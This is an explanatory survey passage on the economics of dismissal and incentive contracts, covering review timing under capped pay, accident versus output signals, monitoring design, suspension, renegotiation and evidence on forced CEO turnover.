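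Pooling evidence over time makes it more precise but also requires larger rewards and penalties. Small changes in the agent's promised value waste little because the principal's payoff can move the opposite way, but large changes are harder to offset. Sugaya and Wolitzky show that the gain from precision and the loss from larger rewards and penalties nearly cancel.

Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce found a larger benefit because their partners could not make such transfers. In Fuchs's model, a principal who gained what the agent lost would have a reason to lie. In both cases the parties have to destroy value, and pooling lets them do so less often.

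The length of the interval therefore matters most to an employer who pays a fixed wage and can only keep or fire the worker. It matters less when pay can absorb most bad results, as in DeMarzo and Sannikov's contract. Radner's reviews are a simple way for patient parties to come close to efficiency, but the parties could also do so by adjusting promised value after every result.

Sugaya and Wolitzky's result concerns the limit as the discount factor approaches 1. Withholding results can still be very valuable when the discount factor is fixed well below 1, and they found such cases in earlier work, including one on collusion between firms.

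### A single review when pay is capped

An employer who cannot offer large bonuses may have a reason to judge before the end. Cetemen, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Midterm Review*, analyse a project of fixed length T during which the principal can hold one review. The agent's output follows

dX = e dt + dW,

where effort e is either 0 or 1 and W is Brownian noise. Working costs the agent c per unit of time. Total pay must lie between 0 and a cap M. The parties see cumulative output only at the review and at the end, and the agent decides once before the review and once after it whether to work.

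All agents are equally able, and early output has no effect on how hard or productive the later work will be. The review therefore cannot help the principal select better agents. It only lets the principal reward or punish early effort by changing what happens next.

Suppose T is 1.5, c is 0.6 and M is 2. Without a review, the best contract pays the full 2 if final output exceeds about 1.02 and nothing otherwise. A working agent exceeds this threshold 65% of the time, so the principal expects to pay 1.31 for work that costs the agent 0.9. Expected output is 1.5, so the principal's expected profit is 0.195.

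With these numbers, Cetemen and colleagues find that the best time for a review is 1.09, about 73% of the way through. Solving their equations for that date gives four outcomes:

| Output at the review | What happens | Agent's expected payoff from then on | Agents who worked | Agents who shirked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.4 | The principal fires him without pay | 0 | 26% | 65% |
| 0.4 to 1.2 | He continues under a hard final standard | 0.12 | 27% | 21% |
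| 1.2 to 1.6 | He continues under an easy final standard | 1.63 | 17% | 7% |
| Above 1.6 | The principal pays him 2 and releases him from the remaining work | 2 | 31% | 6% |

An agent who continues gets 2 if his later output meets the final standard, and nothing otherwise. If he works, this output averages 0.41. The hard standard requires at least 0.98, which he reaches 19% of the time, and the easy standard requires at least −0.57, which he reaches 94% of the time. Working raises his chance of success by about 12 percentage points under either standard, just enough to cover the cost of effort. The principal can therefore get the same later effort while giving the agent very different expected payoffs, and can use the difference to reward what he did before the review.

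Because both parties are risk-neutral, the principal does best to use only the least and most generous contracts that still induce effort, along with the two ways of stopping, and gains nothing from intermediate standards. The best contract uses two, three or all of these four outcomes, depending on how hard it is to motivate early effort.

The review raises the principal's profit from 0.195 to 0.239, but total value falls, as it did when the principal threatened dismissal in the two-period example. More than half of working agents stop at the review, so expected output drops from 1.5 to 1.27. Expected pay drops further, from 1.31 to 1.03. The agent's expected payoff after effort costs falls from 0.41 to 0.27.

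The agents fired at the review had all worked, and the principal could expect a further profit of 0.04 from each by keeping them under the hard standard. As in the earlier models, the principal has to commit to giving up that profit.

The release after an excellent result resembles the upper exit in the models of Spear and Wang and of Sannikov, which occurs because a successful agent becomes too expensive to motivate. But in this case, the principal releases the agent because the contract already promises the highest payment allowed, and the only way to increase the reward is to spare the agent the remaining work.

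### Too early and too late

A very early review does harm because evidence about effort builds up slowly. After a time τ, the average output of workers and shirkers differs by τ, while luck has a standard deviation of √τ, so the gap is √τ standard deviations. If the principal holds the review after one hundredth of the time, there is a hundredth as much early work to motivate, but the evidence is a tenth as strong. The differences in treatment needed to motivate that work therefore shrink only roughly tenfold, while its output shrinks a hundredfold. If the review is early enough, the loss from these differences in treatment exceeds the most the early work can be worth.

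Waiting gives the principal stronger evidence but leaves less future work to use as a reward. At time 1.09, the agent still has 0.41 units of work ahead, and the principal can vary its terms. If the review comes near the end, almost no work remains, and the contract is practically the same as one without a review.

This loss matters only when pay is tightly capped. If M is 5 instead of 2, the best contract without a review pays 5 about 20% of the time. Expected pay is 1.00, only 0.10 above the cost of effort, and the principal keeps 0.50 of a possible 0.60. Cetemen and colleagues find that no review date improves on this. A rare, large prize for the final result lets the principal use all the evidence, much as a rare, large loss does in Fuchs's contract.

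But if M is slightly below 1.96, no contract without a review can make the agent work throughout the project. A contract with a review can still get him to work before the review and, if he continues, after it. This helps explain why reviews are so important in jobs where promotion or tenure matters more than bonuses, although the model assumes such limits on pay and does not test the explanation.

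Some of the details depend on the agent choosing his effort for a whole phase at once. If he can change it at any moment, he may put in less effort under the easy standard, since working a little less barely lowers his 94% chance of success. The principal then has to make that standard harder, which makes it a smaller reward. The four outcomes remain, but the principal relies more on early release.

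The principal can sometimes gain by keeping the review date secret. In one example with a cap of 2.6 and an effort cost of 0.72, the best fixed date is 0.86. Randomizing the date, with a 72% chance of a review at 0.095 and otherwise a review at 0.82, raises the principal's profit by about 5.5%. The agent chooses his effort before he knows the date, so the strong incentives of the later review also motivate him when the review turns out to be early.

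Cetemen and colleagues conclude that short probationary periods must serve some purpose outside their model, such as finding out whether a new employee is able or suits the job. This conclusion depends on the kind of noise they assume. A rare event that is much more likely when an employee shirks can be strong evidence even after a short time, so an early review need not be so costly.

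## Rare failures and steady noise as grounds for dismissal

A chemical plant may run for years without an accident, so a single accident can be strong evidence of carelessness. But its output varies from day to day, so one poor day is very weak evidence of carelessness. This difference matters most when the principal reacts quickly.

*Bad-news events*, such as accidents, become more frequent when the agent shirks, while *good-news events*, such as new orders or discoveries, become more frequent when he works. With Brownian noise, effort only raises average output, and there are no separate events.

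### More frequent reviews

Suppose accidents happen once a year on average if the agent takes care and three times a year if he does not. In a short period of Δ years, the chance of an accident is about Δ with care and 3Δ without it. The likelihood ratio ℓ is therefore 3 whether the period is a day or an hour. By Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce's partnership formula, the loss from mistaken punishments is g/(ℓ − 1), where g is the gain from shirking, so the loss is half that gain however short the period.

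Now suppose successes come three times a year if the agent works and once a year if he shirks, and the bad signal is a period without a success. Over a single day, the probability of no success is 99.2% if he works and 99.7% if he shirks, so ℓ is only 1.005. The formula gives a loss of about 180 times the gain from shirking, and cooperation fails.

Brownian output also becomes less informative as periods shrink. If shirking lowers a year's output by one standard deviation, it lowers a day's output by only about a nineteenth of a daily standard deviation.

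The next table compares the three signals using the earlier numbers for capped penalties, in which the agent gains 1 a year from shirking and loses 10 if dismissed. Each review starts with a clean record, and the principal uses the rule that deters shirking with the fewest mistakes.

| Time between reviews | Working agents fired within a year: accidents | Missing successes | Noisy output |
|---|---|---|---|
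| One year | 0.1% | 1.6% | 1.4% |
| One month | 1.2% | 43% | 8% |
| One week | 2.3% | 93% | 18% |
| One day | 4.5% | Almost 100% | 42% |

More frequent reviews increase mistaken terminations in every column, but with accidents the share levels off at about 5%. When reviews are yearly, the principal can wait for five or six accidents before firing anyone. When they are very frequent, two accidents almost never fall in the same period, so she has to act on single accidents. Shirking causes two extra accidents a year. If she fires the agent after one accident in 20, chosen by lottery, a shirker loses an extra 1 a year in expectation (2 × 0.05 × 10), which is enough to deter him.

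The other two columns have no such limit, and the problem is worse than the table shows. If a hard-working agent is likely to lose his job within months, the job is not worth 10 to him, so the threat of dismissal would no longer deter shirking.

A success is good evidence of work, but it is of little use to partners who already cooperate fully, because they have nothing better to give each other after one. They can only take something away when no success comes, which is nearly all the time. A principal who can pay bonuses can avoid this problem by paying for each success when it arrives.

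Fudenberg and Levine (2005), in *Continuous Time Limits of Repeated Games with Imperfect Public Monitoring*, found the same pattern for a long-lived player who faces a series of short-lived partners. As periods shrink, punishing accidents can still support some cooperation, but punishing a lack of successes supports none. Punishing low output also supports none if output is Brownian and shirking changes only its average.

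That last condition may not hold. Shirking may also make output more variable, as when a trader takes hidden risks, and extreme results then become strong evidence of shirking. If shirking raises the standard deviation by 10%, a result more than four of a working agent's standard deviations from average is over four times as likely from a shirker, and one more than five away is nearly ten times as likely, however short the period. Fudenberg and Levine show that the loss can then disappear as periods shrink and the long-lived player becomes patient.

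### Destroying value and transferring it

Sannikov and Skrzypacz (2010), in *The Role of Information in Repeated Games with Frequent Actions*, extended the comparison to two-player games in general. The players in their model see a mixture of Brownian noise and Poisson events, which are discrete events that arrive at random times. This mixture covers many cases because any signal process whose changes are independent and follow the same distribution over time splits into these two parts.

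Players can punish a bad signal by burning value, which leaves them worse off as a group, as when a cartel responds to a low market price with a price war. They can also transfer value, so that one player's future payoff falls and the other's rises. Sannikov and Skrzypacz prove that when players act very frequently, Poisson events can support both kinds of punishment, but Brownian information can support only transfers.

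The reason is how fast the chance of punishing a working agent falls as periods get shorter. Over a period of length Δ, an agent's gain from shirking is proportional to Δ. No penalty can exceed the value of the relationship, so deterrence requires that shirking raise the chance of punishment by an amount also proportional to Δ. With accidents, the chance of punishing a working agent is proportional to Δ too, so the number of mistakes per year stays about the same as periods shrink. With Brownian noise, that chance is roughly proportional to √Δ. If periods are a hundredth as long, a mistake is only about a tenth as likely in each period, so there are about ten times as many mistakes per year.

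Punishing only extremely bad output, as in Mirrlees's example, does not avoid this, because the penalty has a ceiling.

Transfers are impossible when a bad signal does not show who shirked, as in the partnership model. In earlier work, Sannikov and Skrzypacz found that this problem prevents two firms selling identical goods from colluding when they act frequently and learn about each other only from a noisy market price.

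### Why a contract can still fire on noisy output

DeMarzo and Sannikov's continuous-time contract fires agents on the basis of Brownian cash flow. It lowers the agent's promised value a little after a bad day, rather than firing him, and raises it by the same amount after an equally good day. These small adjustments make the contract compatible with the other result, which seems to rule out dismissal based on Brownian cash flow.

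Over a short period, the agent's promised value W moves by about λσ√Δ, as often up as down. If the principal's profit b(W) were a straight line, these movements would not change her profit on average. Because b curves downward, she loses about ½λ²σ²|b″(W)|Δ, which is the last term in the earlier equation for her profit. If periods are a hundredth as long, each movement is a tenth as large and the loss from it is a hundredth as large, so the yearly loss does not change. A penalty that can only lower the agent's payoff has no upward movements to offset it, so the yearly loss from it would rise tenfold.

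When W is high, these movements are ordinary transfers, because a bad result reduces what the principal owes the agent and increases the principal's expected profit. When W is low, a bad result hurts both parties because it brings dismissal closer, but a good result helps both, so the average effect is still small.

Termination is the last in a series of consequences, and nearly all the earlier ones change the agent's future pay. The contract must also be able to reward good results. In DeMarzo and Sannikov's contract, the principal pays the agent cash once his promised value W reaches W₁. An employer who pays a fixed wage, requires effort at all times and sees only Brownian output can reward good results only with greater job security. The agent's promised value would have to keep rising with good results, but it can never exceed the value of a permanent job. An agent close to that limit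 has too little to gain from further good results and would reduce his effort. If he can change his effort at any moment, no contract under these terms can make him work throughout. The employer has to offer something beyond job security, such as raises or lighter duties, or find a different kind of evidence about his effort.

### Large accidents and shrinking firms

Accidents raise a different problem for a principal who uses promised value, because each one has to reduce that value by a large amount at once. *Accident Risk, Limited Liability and Dynamic Moral Hazard* (Biais, Mariotti and colleagues, 2008) gives industrial hazards, medical errors and bad bank loans as examples. The damage can far exceed what the person responsible for preventing it could pay.

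Suppose a manager runs ten identical sites. Neglecting safety saves him 2 a year per site, or 20 in all, and raises the total number of accidents from one to three a year. To deter neglect, each accident must reduce his promised value by at least 10, so that the two extra accidents cancel the saving of 20.

If the agent's promised value is 15 when an accident happens, it falls to 5. He then has only 5 left to lose, which is too little to make him careful with ten sites. The principal could fire him, or she could close five sites, so that neglect saves him only 10 a year and a penalty of 5 per accident is enough to deter it. This assumes that a smaller firm has accidents just as often, but that each does proportionately less damage. If his promised value had been 20 or more before the accident, she would not have needed to close any sites.

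The best contract in *Large Risks, Limited Liability, and Dynamic Moral Hazard* (Biais, Mariotti and colleagues, 2010) includes downsizing of this kind. In their model, the principal can shrink the firm at no cost but has to pay adjustment costs to expand it. She invests only after a long enough spell without losses, and pays the manager only if the good record then continues. A loss stops his pay immediately, further losses stop investment as well, and accumulated losses lead to downsizing.

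The firm in the example can shrink many times without closing completely. With five sites left, an accident lowers the manager's promised value by 5, and a careful manager expects one accident a year. To offset that expected loss, his promised value must grow by 5 a year between accidents, in addition to interest. If the next accident comes after three months, his promised value has recovered from 5 to about 6.25 and then falls to 1.25. The principal closes three quarters of the remaining business. Under this contract, a careful manager with a run of bad luck loses his firm in large pieces, whereas under DeMarzo and Sannikov's he keeps the whole project until he loses all of it at once.

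Large accidents can also change how a principal ends her relationship with an agent. Possamaï and Rossato (2024), in *Golden parachutes under the threat of accidents*, added accidents of random size to Sannikov's model, in which the agent also controls the Brownian part of output. When the agent is less patient than the principal and accidents are small, the principal prefers to retire him on a pension. If accidents are costly enough, she may prefer to end the contract, depending on how much she owes him. They do not settle when the best contract with hidden effort includes such exits, because the equation describing that contract is too hard to solve.

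### When the principal chooses what to monitor

In all these models, the principal takes the signal as given. In *Dynamic Monitoring Design*, Wong (2023) instead lets the principal choose any signal about effort, at a cost that rises with its precision. The agent earns a fixed wage, and the principal commits in advance to a plan for monitoring and employment. In one of Wong's examples, a medical board can look for strong evidence of malpractice that would lead it to revoke a physician's license, or collect many weak signals that together would lead to a suspension.

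If the principal requires effort at all times, the best plan is to monitor for rare bad news and fire the agent the first time it arrives. The bad news is "inconclusive", so the principal fires some agents who worked. The longer the agent stays in the job, the more precise and less frequent the bad news becomes.

The result depends on three assumptions about the cost of monitoring:

- The cost of a test is the average, over its possible results, of a cost that depends only on each result's likelihood ratio. Running a test half the time therefore costs half as much.
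- Getting a given amount of evidence from one test costs no more than building it up from two tests of the same effort.
- The cost of precision rises steeply enough at the extremes that the principal never wants a perfect test. Without some such condition, there might be no best plan, as in Mirrlees's example.

The first assumption explains why the bad news arrives at random times. Suppose the principal tests the agent once a week. She could instead decide twice a week, by something like a coin toss, whether to run the same test. The average cost and the incentive would be about the same, and the agent would get no extra information to exploit, because his prospects would not change when no test took place. Dividing the week further leads to tests that are rare and unpredictable. Shorter periods usually hurt the principal when she has to react to many weak signals, but here they help her.

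The second assumption explains why some test result must be bad enough for the principal to fire the agent immediately. If every result led to another test, she could combine the two tests into one stronger test at the later date. She would pay no more, she would pay later, and the agent would see no intermediate result that he could adjust his effort to.

Let W be the value of the job to the agent, k the yearly cost of his effort, and f the yearly rate at which bad news reaches a working agent. Shirking raises that rate to fℓ, so he works if

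f(ℓ − 1)W = k.

The principal can satisfy this condition with frequent weak evidence or with rare strong evidence. As W rises, dismissal becomes a larger penalty and she needs it less often. But dismissal also makes the agent's promised value swing more widely, which lowers her expected profit because her profit function is concave. She therefore spends more on making each piece of bad news reliable.

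Suppose the wage is worth 2 a year to the agent, effort costs him 1, and both parties discount at 10%, so that a permanent job is worth 10. Suppose also that a signal with likelihood ratio ℓ costs ℓ − 1 − log ℓ, which is Wong's main example. Solving Wong's equations for an agent whose job is worth 5 at the start gives the following path:

| Years without bad news | Value of the job | Likelihood ratio of bad news | Bad news per year for a working agent | Agents still employed |
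|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 1.5 | 0.40 | 100% |
| 3.3 | 7.5 | 2.5 | 0.09 | 56% |
| 9.9 | 9 | 5.5 | 0.025 | 41% |
| 31 | 9.9 | 50 | 0.002 | 34% |

None of the agents in the table shirk, but two thirds are eventually fired, most of them in the first few years, on evidence that is only 1.5 to 2.5 times as common among agents who shirk. The other third are never fired, unlike agents in DeMarzo and Sannikov's contract. A principal who earned more from the relationship would start agents further down the table, as if they had already served some years, and would fire fewer of them by mistake.

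Greater patience does not raise the share of agents who survive. If both parties discounted at 5% instead of 10%, each stage would last twice as long, but still only a third of agents would survive. Patient parties can come close to full efficiency when the signal is fixed, as in Radner's reviews, but here the principal chooses the signal and responds to patience by monitoring less.

Limits on monitoring can change which evidence the principal seeks. *Dynamic Contracting with Flexible Monitoring* (Dai, Wang and Yang, 2019) studies a principal who divides a limited monitoring capacity between seeking evidence that the agent worked and seeking evidence that he did not. When his promised value is low, she looks only for evidence of work and rewards him for it. Wong says the two models differ because, with capacity fixed, conclusive proof of shirking arrives too rarely to deter an agent who has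 little to lose, whereas the principal in Wong's model can switch to weaker evidence that arrives more often.

The principal may also do better if she can let the agent shirk as a reward. In that version of Wong's model, she sets a trial period of fixed length during which signals again become rarer and more precise. She dismisses the agent after bad news and grants tenure, a permanent job in which the agent no longer has to work, after good news. In some cases, the agent is always either dismissed or tenured by the end of the trial, as in an up-or-out system. In others, the principal keeps monitoring after the trial for both kinds of news at a constant rate.

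Monitoring can also decline with tenure because the principal has learned the agent's type. In *Dynamic Screening and the Dual Roles of Monitoring*, Dhruva Bhaskar (2025) studied agents who differ in type. The principal first uses monitoring to identify low types, whom she encourages to shirk, and later to keep high types working. During a probation, she monitors high types more than their own incentives require, to discourage low types from imitating them. Monitoring then falls as the agent's record improves. An outsider who saw only that long-serving employees face fewer checks could not tell this explanation from Wong's.

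In Wong's model, very precise monitoring can eventually cost more than the agent's work is worth. The table's starting value of 5 is best for a principal who earns about 0.074 a year from the agent after wages but before monitoring costs, measured in the same units as the cost of a signal. After about five and a half years without bad news, she would do better to fire him and save the cost of monitoring. She must therefore be able to commit to her promise to keep him, just as the principal in earlier models had to commit to her threat to fire him. If she earned more than 0.1 a year, she would always want to keep an agent with a clean record, and the prospect that he would shirk forever if she broke the plan would be enough to make her follow it.

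## Suspension, replacement and renegotiation

Under DeMarzo and Sannikov's contract, the principal fires the agent when his promised value falls to his outside option, because she can no longer punish him by lowering it further. She could instead stop asking him to work until his promised value rises above his outside option again.

### Unpaid idleness as an alternative to firing

DeMarzo and Sannikov derived their contract for a principal who wants the agent to work at all times. Zhu (2013), in *Optimal Contracts with Shirking*, dropped that restriction and found that the best contract sometimes punishes poor results with a *suspension*, a period without pay or incentives after which the agent resumes work. Grochulski and Zhang then compared suspension with firing in Sannikov's model, where the agent is risk-averse.

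Suspension works because the agent's promised value, W, grows with interest while he is suspended. The principal makes no payments and ignores results during this time, so nothing reduces what she owes him. If the agent gets no benefit from idleness and discounts the future at 10% a year, W grows at 10% a year.

Suppose the agent's outside option is worth 5. If the principal fires him, he gets 5 immediately. If she suspends him for two years, he gets nothing during that time and then returns to a job worth 6.11, which is worth 5 when discounted to the start of the suspension. Both punishments leave him with 5, so they deter shirking equally well. He also has no reason to quit during the suspension, because the job becomes worth more than his outside option as he waits.

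Suspension works only if idleness is worse for the agent than his outside option. In the four-year example, the outside option was worth nothing, so W would start at zero and stay there however long the suspension lasted. The agent in Sannikov's basic model has no outside job either, and Sannikov concluded that temporary breaks from effort were not worthwhile. Suspension would also fail if the agent could take a temporary job as good as his outside option, because he would collect that value while he waited.

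A suspension can be shorter if it is less pleasant. Raising W from 5 to 6 takes 1.8 years of plain idleness, but 2.9 years if the agent enjoys the free time as much as an income of 0.2 a year, and only 1.3 years if the principal gives him tedious work that he dislikes as much as losing 0.2 a year. The work must need no incentives. Grochulski and Zhang give the example of a professor who gets a heavy teaching load after a period of little research.

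In *Sticky Incentives and Dynamic Agency* (Zhu, 2011), the principal is more patient than the agent. Zhu explains that she does not much mind waiting for a profitable contract to resume, and she may suspend the agent before W falls to his outside option. Grochulski and Zhang's principal is only as patient as the agent, and she does not suspend him until W reaches his outside option.

In both models, the best contract divides the suspension into countless tiny spells with work in between. Cao, Sun and Tian, in *Punish Underperformance with Suspension*, consider this impractical because switching so often would be costly. In their model, the agent's effort brings in sales at random times, and the principal pays a fixed cost whenever the agent returns to work. She gives him a deadline for the next sale. If he misses it, she suspends him for a fixed period and then sets a new deadline. If each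 sale is valuable enough, she never suspends him, and if restarting costs too much, she does not hire him. Suspension is also useless in their model if she and the agent are equally patient.

### When suspension is worth the wait

As before, let R be the agent's outside option, L the firm's outside option, and r the discount rate of both parties. Let F(W) be the firm's profit under the best contract in which it fires the agent when W falls to R, so F(R) = L.

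If the firm suspends the agent for a short time Δ instead of firing him, his promised value rises by rRΔ. This raises the firm's expected profit by F′(R)rRΔ. But the firm has to wait for L, which costs it rLΔ. Suspension is therefore better if

R F′(R) ≥ L.

The next table applies this condition to a firm whose outside option is worth 3, with a discount rate of 10%. The figures in the second column are invented for illustration.

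| Agent's outside option | Profit gained per extra unit of promised value | Yearly gain from suspension | Yearly cost of waiting | Better response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.2 | 0.24 | 0.30 | Fire |
| 4 | 1.0 | 0.40 | 0.30 | Suspend |
| 7 | 0.3 | 0.21 | 0.30 | Fire |

A lower outside option for the firm always favors suspension, because the firm then gives up less by waiting. If L is zero, suspension is better than firing in every profitable relationship where it is feasible.

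A better outside option makes W grow faster during a suspension, so the agent returns sooner, but it also makes him more expensive to employ, so the firm earns less profit after he returns. Suspension is therefore most useful when the outside option is moderate, because suspensions take too long when it is poor and the relationship is hardly worth saving when it is very good.

A better outside option can therefore make an agent less likely to leave. If it rises from 2 to 4 in the table, the firm suspends the agent instead of firing him. In Grochulski and Zhang's model, the relationship can then end only when the agent retires after success. A small change in either party's outside option can make the average job considerably longer, even if the work stays the same.

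### Which jobs should have suspensions

Grochulski and Zhang predict that firms will use suspension in mid-level jobs and dismissal in low-level and top-level ones. Firms can replace low-level workers cheaply, and top-level workers have excellent alternatives. Skilled mid-level workers are harder to replace, and their alternatives are only moderately good. Mid-level jobs should also last longest.

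Experience that is useful only within one firm could also explain long mid-level careers, so such careers alone would not confirm the theory. A better test would follow workers with poor results and record whether the employer fired them, suspended them or moved them to closely supervised work at lower pay. If a new licensing rule made replacements scarce, employers should switch from firing to suspending. If workers' alternatives to the job improved, dismissals for poor results should fall where those alternatives had been poor and rise where they had already been good.

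Existing practice provides weak support. Drawing on conversations with someone who worked at one of Hong Kong's largest estate agencies, Cao and colleagues report that agencies there often suspend sales staff without pay after a period of poor performance. But these suspensions may end when new business arises, which suggests that weak demand partly explains them. Cao and colleagues also acknowledge that employers have used furloughs mostly to ease financial pressure, so a count of unpaid leave would be poor evidence about incentives.

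The length of suspensions is another problem. At a discount rate of 10%, two weeks without pay raise an agent's promised value by only about 0.4%. An occasional short suspension may work as a warning, but it can do little to restore the agent's stake in the job. Evidence for the model would have to show that workers with poor records spend substantial time suspended.

### Replacing the agent

The firm's outside option often consists of hiring someone else. In Sannikov's model, a new agent is worth the highest profit the firm can expect at the start of a contract, minus the cost c of replacing the old agent:

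L = F(W*) − c,

where W* is the promised value at which the firm's profit peaks. DeMarzo and Sannikov use the same formula. The value of replacement and the value of the contract depend on each other, so the principal has to solve for both together. An extra dollar of L raises the profit from a new contract by less than a dollar, because the firm collects it only when it fires the agent.

The formula also shows how much bad luck a new agent can have before being fired. The firm's profit is F(W*) when a new agent starts and L at the firing threshold, and the difference is the replacement cost c. If c is small, new agents must therefore start close to the threshold. The distance is roughly proportional to the square root of c, because the profit curve is nearly flat around its peak, so a firm that can replace agents at a quarter of the cost gives each new one about half the margin for bad luck.

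In the earlier cash-flow example with a standard deviation of 10, luck moves promised value by about 5 a year. Leaving aside interest and payments, the firm would within a year fire 69% of agents who start 2 above the threshold and 84% of those who start 1 above it.

A firm that can replace agents at low cost also treats them differently while they are employed. In one of Grochulski and Zhang's numerical examples, the firm's outside option, L, is worth 90% of its expected profit from a new contract. This firm demands more effort, promises the agent less and keeps him for a much shorter time than a firm with no outside option. It also exposes him to more risk, because ending the contract early lets it collect L sooner. Sannikov likewise finds that, at any given wage, an agent works at least as hard if the firm can replace him as he would if it could not.

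When the replacement cost c is small, firing destroys little value, because the firm loses only c and the fired agent's successor gains a job worth W*. But a hard-working agent who has had bad luck gets no compensation. He loses little if the firm fires him soon after hiring him, because it had promised him barely more than his outside option. He loses much more if good results had first raised his promised value, and much of that loss is a gain for the firm, which no longer owes him the pay.

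### Why an agent may not believe the threat

The firm's temptation to forgive the agent also depends on the replacement cost, c. At the firing threshold, the firm could save c by giving him the contract it would offer a newcomer, and he would gain W* − R. If c is close to zero, the firm has almost no reason to relent, so the agent can believe that it will fire him. Both sides have a lot to gain from restarting the contract if he is hard to replace.

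As in the two-period example, an agent who expects forgiveness has too little reason to work. In DeMarzo and Sannikov's version with a credit line, lenders would forgive part of the debt to avoid a default, and a manager who foresaw this could steal from the firm at the lenders' expense.

Suspension lets the firm forgive an agent in exchange for a longer wait for his pay, which Zhu describes as the agent "buying" forgiveness. The threat of suspension also has a credibility problem. In Grochulski and Zhang's best contract, the firm's profit still rises with W at the point of suspension, so both parties would gain by skipping the idle time and returning to work at once.

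### Firing by lottery

DeMarzo and Sannikov also derived a *renegotiation-proof* contract, one that the parties would never both want to rewrite. If the principal's profit b(W) rises with W, both parties gain by raising W, so a renegotiation-proof contract has to keep W out of that range. Its lower bound R* is higher than the agent's outside option R and satisfies

b(R*) = L and b′(R*) = 0.

If a bad result would push W below R* by a small amount x, the principal uses a lottery, unlike in the original contract. She fires the agent with probability x/(R* − R) and otherwise sets W to R*, so his expected value is R* − x. Firing him for certain would punish him too much, because his value would drop to R, and keeping him at R* for certain would punish him too little.

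For example, if R = 0 and R* = 2, a result that would lower W to 1.9 brings a 5% chance of dismissal. If the agent keeps having small setbacks of this kind, his chance of still having the job is 37% once they total 2.

The principal is willing to accept either result of the lottery because she expects L in both cases. But this also means she can never expect more than L from the relationship, however productive the agent is. Investors can recover their capital only if the liquidation value covers it. A project that would be profitable under a binding threat of dismissal may therefore get no funding if everyone expects the parties to renegotiate.

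Suspension is another solution. Grochulski and Zhang show that if the firm's outside option is worth nothing, suspending the agent at the higher bound is as good as the lottery, and the firm never fires him. In Zhu's model, the project can still earn something while the agent is idle, so a renegotiation-proof contract with suspensions can be worth more than L to the principal. But if she sets the bound too high, the agent spends more time idle than necessary and her profit falls.

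### When only the principal can judge the work

If only the principal can judge the work, the agent also has to trust her evaluation. Levin's *Relational Incentive Contracts* (2003) analyzes this problem in relational contracts, agreements that the parties keep because they value their future together. Bhaskar and colleagues explain the solution that Levin and W. Bentley MacLeod proposed in 2003. The principal pays a bonus for good work, and if she does not pay it, the relationship ends with some probability. She then expects to lose as much from giving a bad evaluation as she saves on the bonus, so she has no reason to lie.

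In the original example, the agent works only if a success leaves him 3.33 better off than a failure. Suppose the task now repeats indefinitely and the future of the relationship is worth 20 to each party. Let β be the bonus and q the probability that the relationship ends after a bad evaluation. The agent works if

β + 20q = 3.33,

and the principal is willing to be honest if

β = 20q.

The solution is a bonus of 1.67 and an 8.3% chance that the relationship ends after a bad evaluation. A bad evaluation therefore costs the parties 3.33 on average, and the principal bears half of that. Since a working agent fails 20% of the time, the parties lose 0.67 per period on average even if he always works and the principal always tells the truth.

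Dividing the future value differently does not reduce this loss. If the agent receives all 40, the bonus is zero and the threat of dismissal provides the whole incentive, as in Fuchs's contract. The parties could instead keep the job and destroy money, for instance by having the principal pay a third party whenever she reports a failure. Only less frequent evaluations, as in Fuchs's model, reduce the loss.

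When the principal can replace the agent cheaply, her threat of dismissal is easier to believe because she loses little by carrying it out. But her promise of a bonus is harder to believe, because if ending the relationship costs her only c, she has no reason to pay a promised bonus larger than c.

### Reputation and fixed rules

According to *Theoretical Foundations of Relational Incentive Contracts* (Watson, 2021), almost all contracts rely on both outside enforcement and self-enforcement. A principal can likewise make a threat of dismissal believable by writing it into a rule or by protecting a reputation for carrying out such threats.

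The two-period example shows how much future hiring it takes to make a threat of dismissal credible. The threat raised the principal's expected profit by 1.07 per agent, but after a failure she could earn 1.33 by breaking her word. Suppose later agents would hear about this and never believe the threat again. She should then keep her word if she expects to hire at least 1.25 more agents on average, which requires at least a 56% chance of another hire after each one. A firm about to close, or an owner who will only ever employ one manager, expects too little future hiring to make keeping its word worthwhile.

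Later agents must also be able to tell that the principal made an exception. This is easy if everyone can see the sales record and the required minimum. It is much harder if the principal judges the work herself, because outsiders cannot distinguish leniency from a good evaluation.

A fixed rule does not depend on future hiring, but it needs results that an outsider can verify. It also fails if the two parties can agree to cancel it, so a third party, such as a lender whose consent the contract requires, must have the power to refuse. The third party should not share in the gains from an exception, or it will be tempted to allow one. A rule can allow for bad luck that everyone can verify, such as roadworks outside a shop, if it specifies the allowance in advance.

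Rules based on good measures of performance can also weaken agreements that rely on reputation. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy show that if the measures are close enough to perfect, no such agreement is feasible. A firm that breaks its word can then fall back on a formal contract that works almost as well, so it has little to lose. In other circumstances, better measures make the relationship more valuable, so the firm has more reason to keep its word.

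## What data on real dismissals show

Employers rarely publish their rules for firing people, so researchers have to infer them from who loses a job and when. The most useful studies separate bad luck from bad work. Researchers can compare a chief executive's (CEO's) firm with the rest of its industry, or judge a football coach by the chances the team created as well as the goals it scored.

### Do boards allow for bad luck?

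Everyone can see an industry-wide downturn, and the CEO of one firm did not cause it. By Holmström's informativeness principle, a board should allow for the downturn before judging its CEO.

In *CEO turnover and relative performance evaluation*, Jenter and Kanaan (2015) tested whether boards allow for bad luck when they dismiss CEOs, using 3,365 CEO departures between 1993 and 2009. They separated the part of each firm's performance explained by its industry from the rest. When the industry part fell from the 90th to the 10th percentile, the probability that the board forced out the CEO doubled. It would have had no effect if boards allowed fully for bad luck. About half of the dismissals in the worst-hit industries would therefore not have happened in the best-performing ones. Jenter and Kanaan found that boards make some allowance, especially for movements of the whole market, but not enough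 to remove the effect.

Earlier studies of the 1970s and 1980s found that boards allowed for such shocks. In a draft of their paper, Jenter and Kanaan concluded that the standard model of CEO turnover was too simple to capture how forced departures depend on performance. Some dismissals after industry downturns may be sensible, because a shrinking industry may need a different kind of CEO and a firm's exposure to its industry is partly the CEO's choice. *Governance and CEO Turnover* (Fisman et al., 2014) suggests instead that boards may make more errors when shareholders have a lot of influence over the decision.

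A narrower test compares firms whose results are almost the same. A CEO whose firm's shares return slightly less than the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, is no worse than one whose firm slightly beats it. Yet *Uninformative Performance Signals and Forced CEO Turnover* (2021) reports that boards are more likely to dismiss the CEO whose firm narrowly missed the index. Between 1993 and 2018, boards became more sensitive to these narrow misses, while a similar sensitivity to absolute returns declined.

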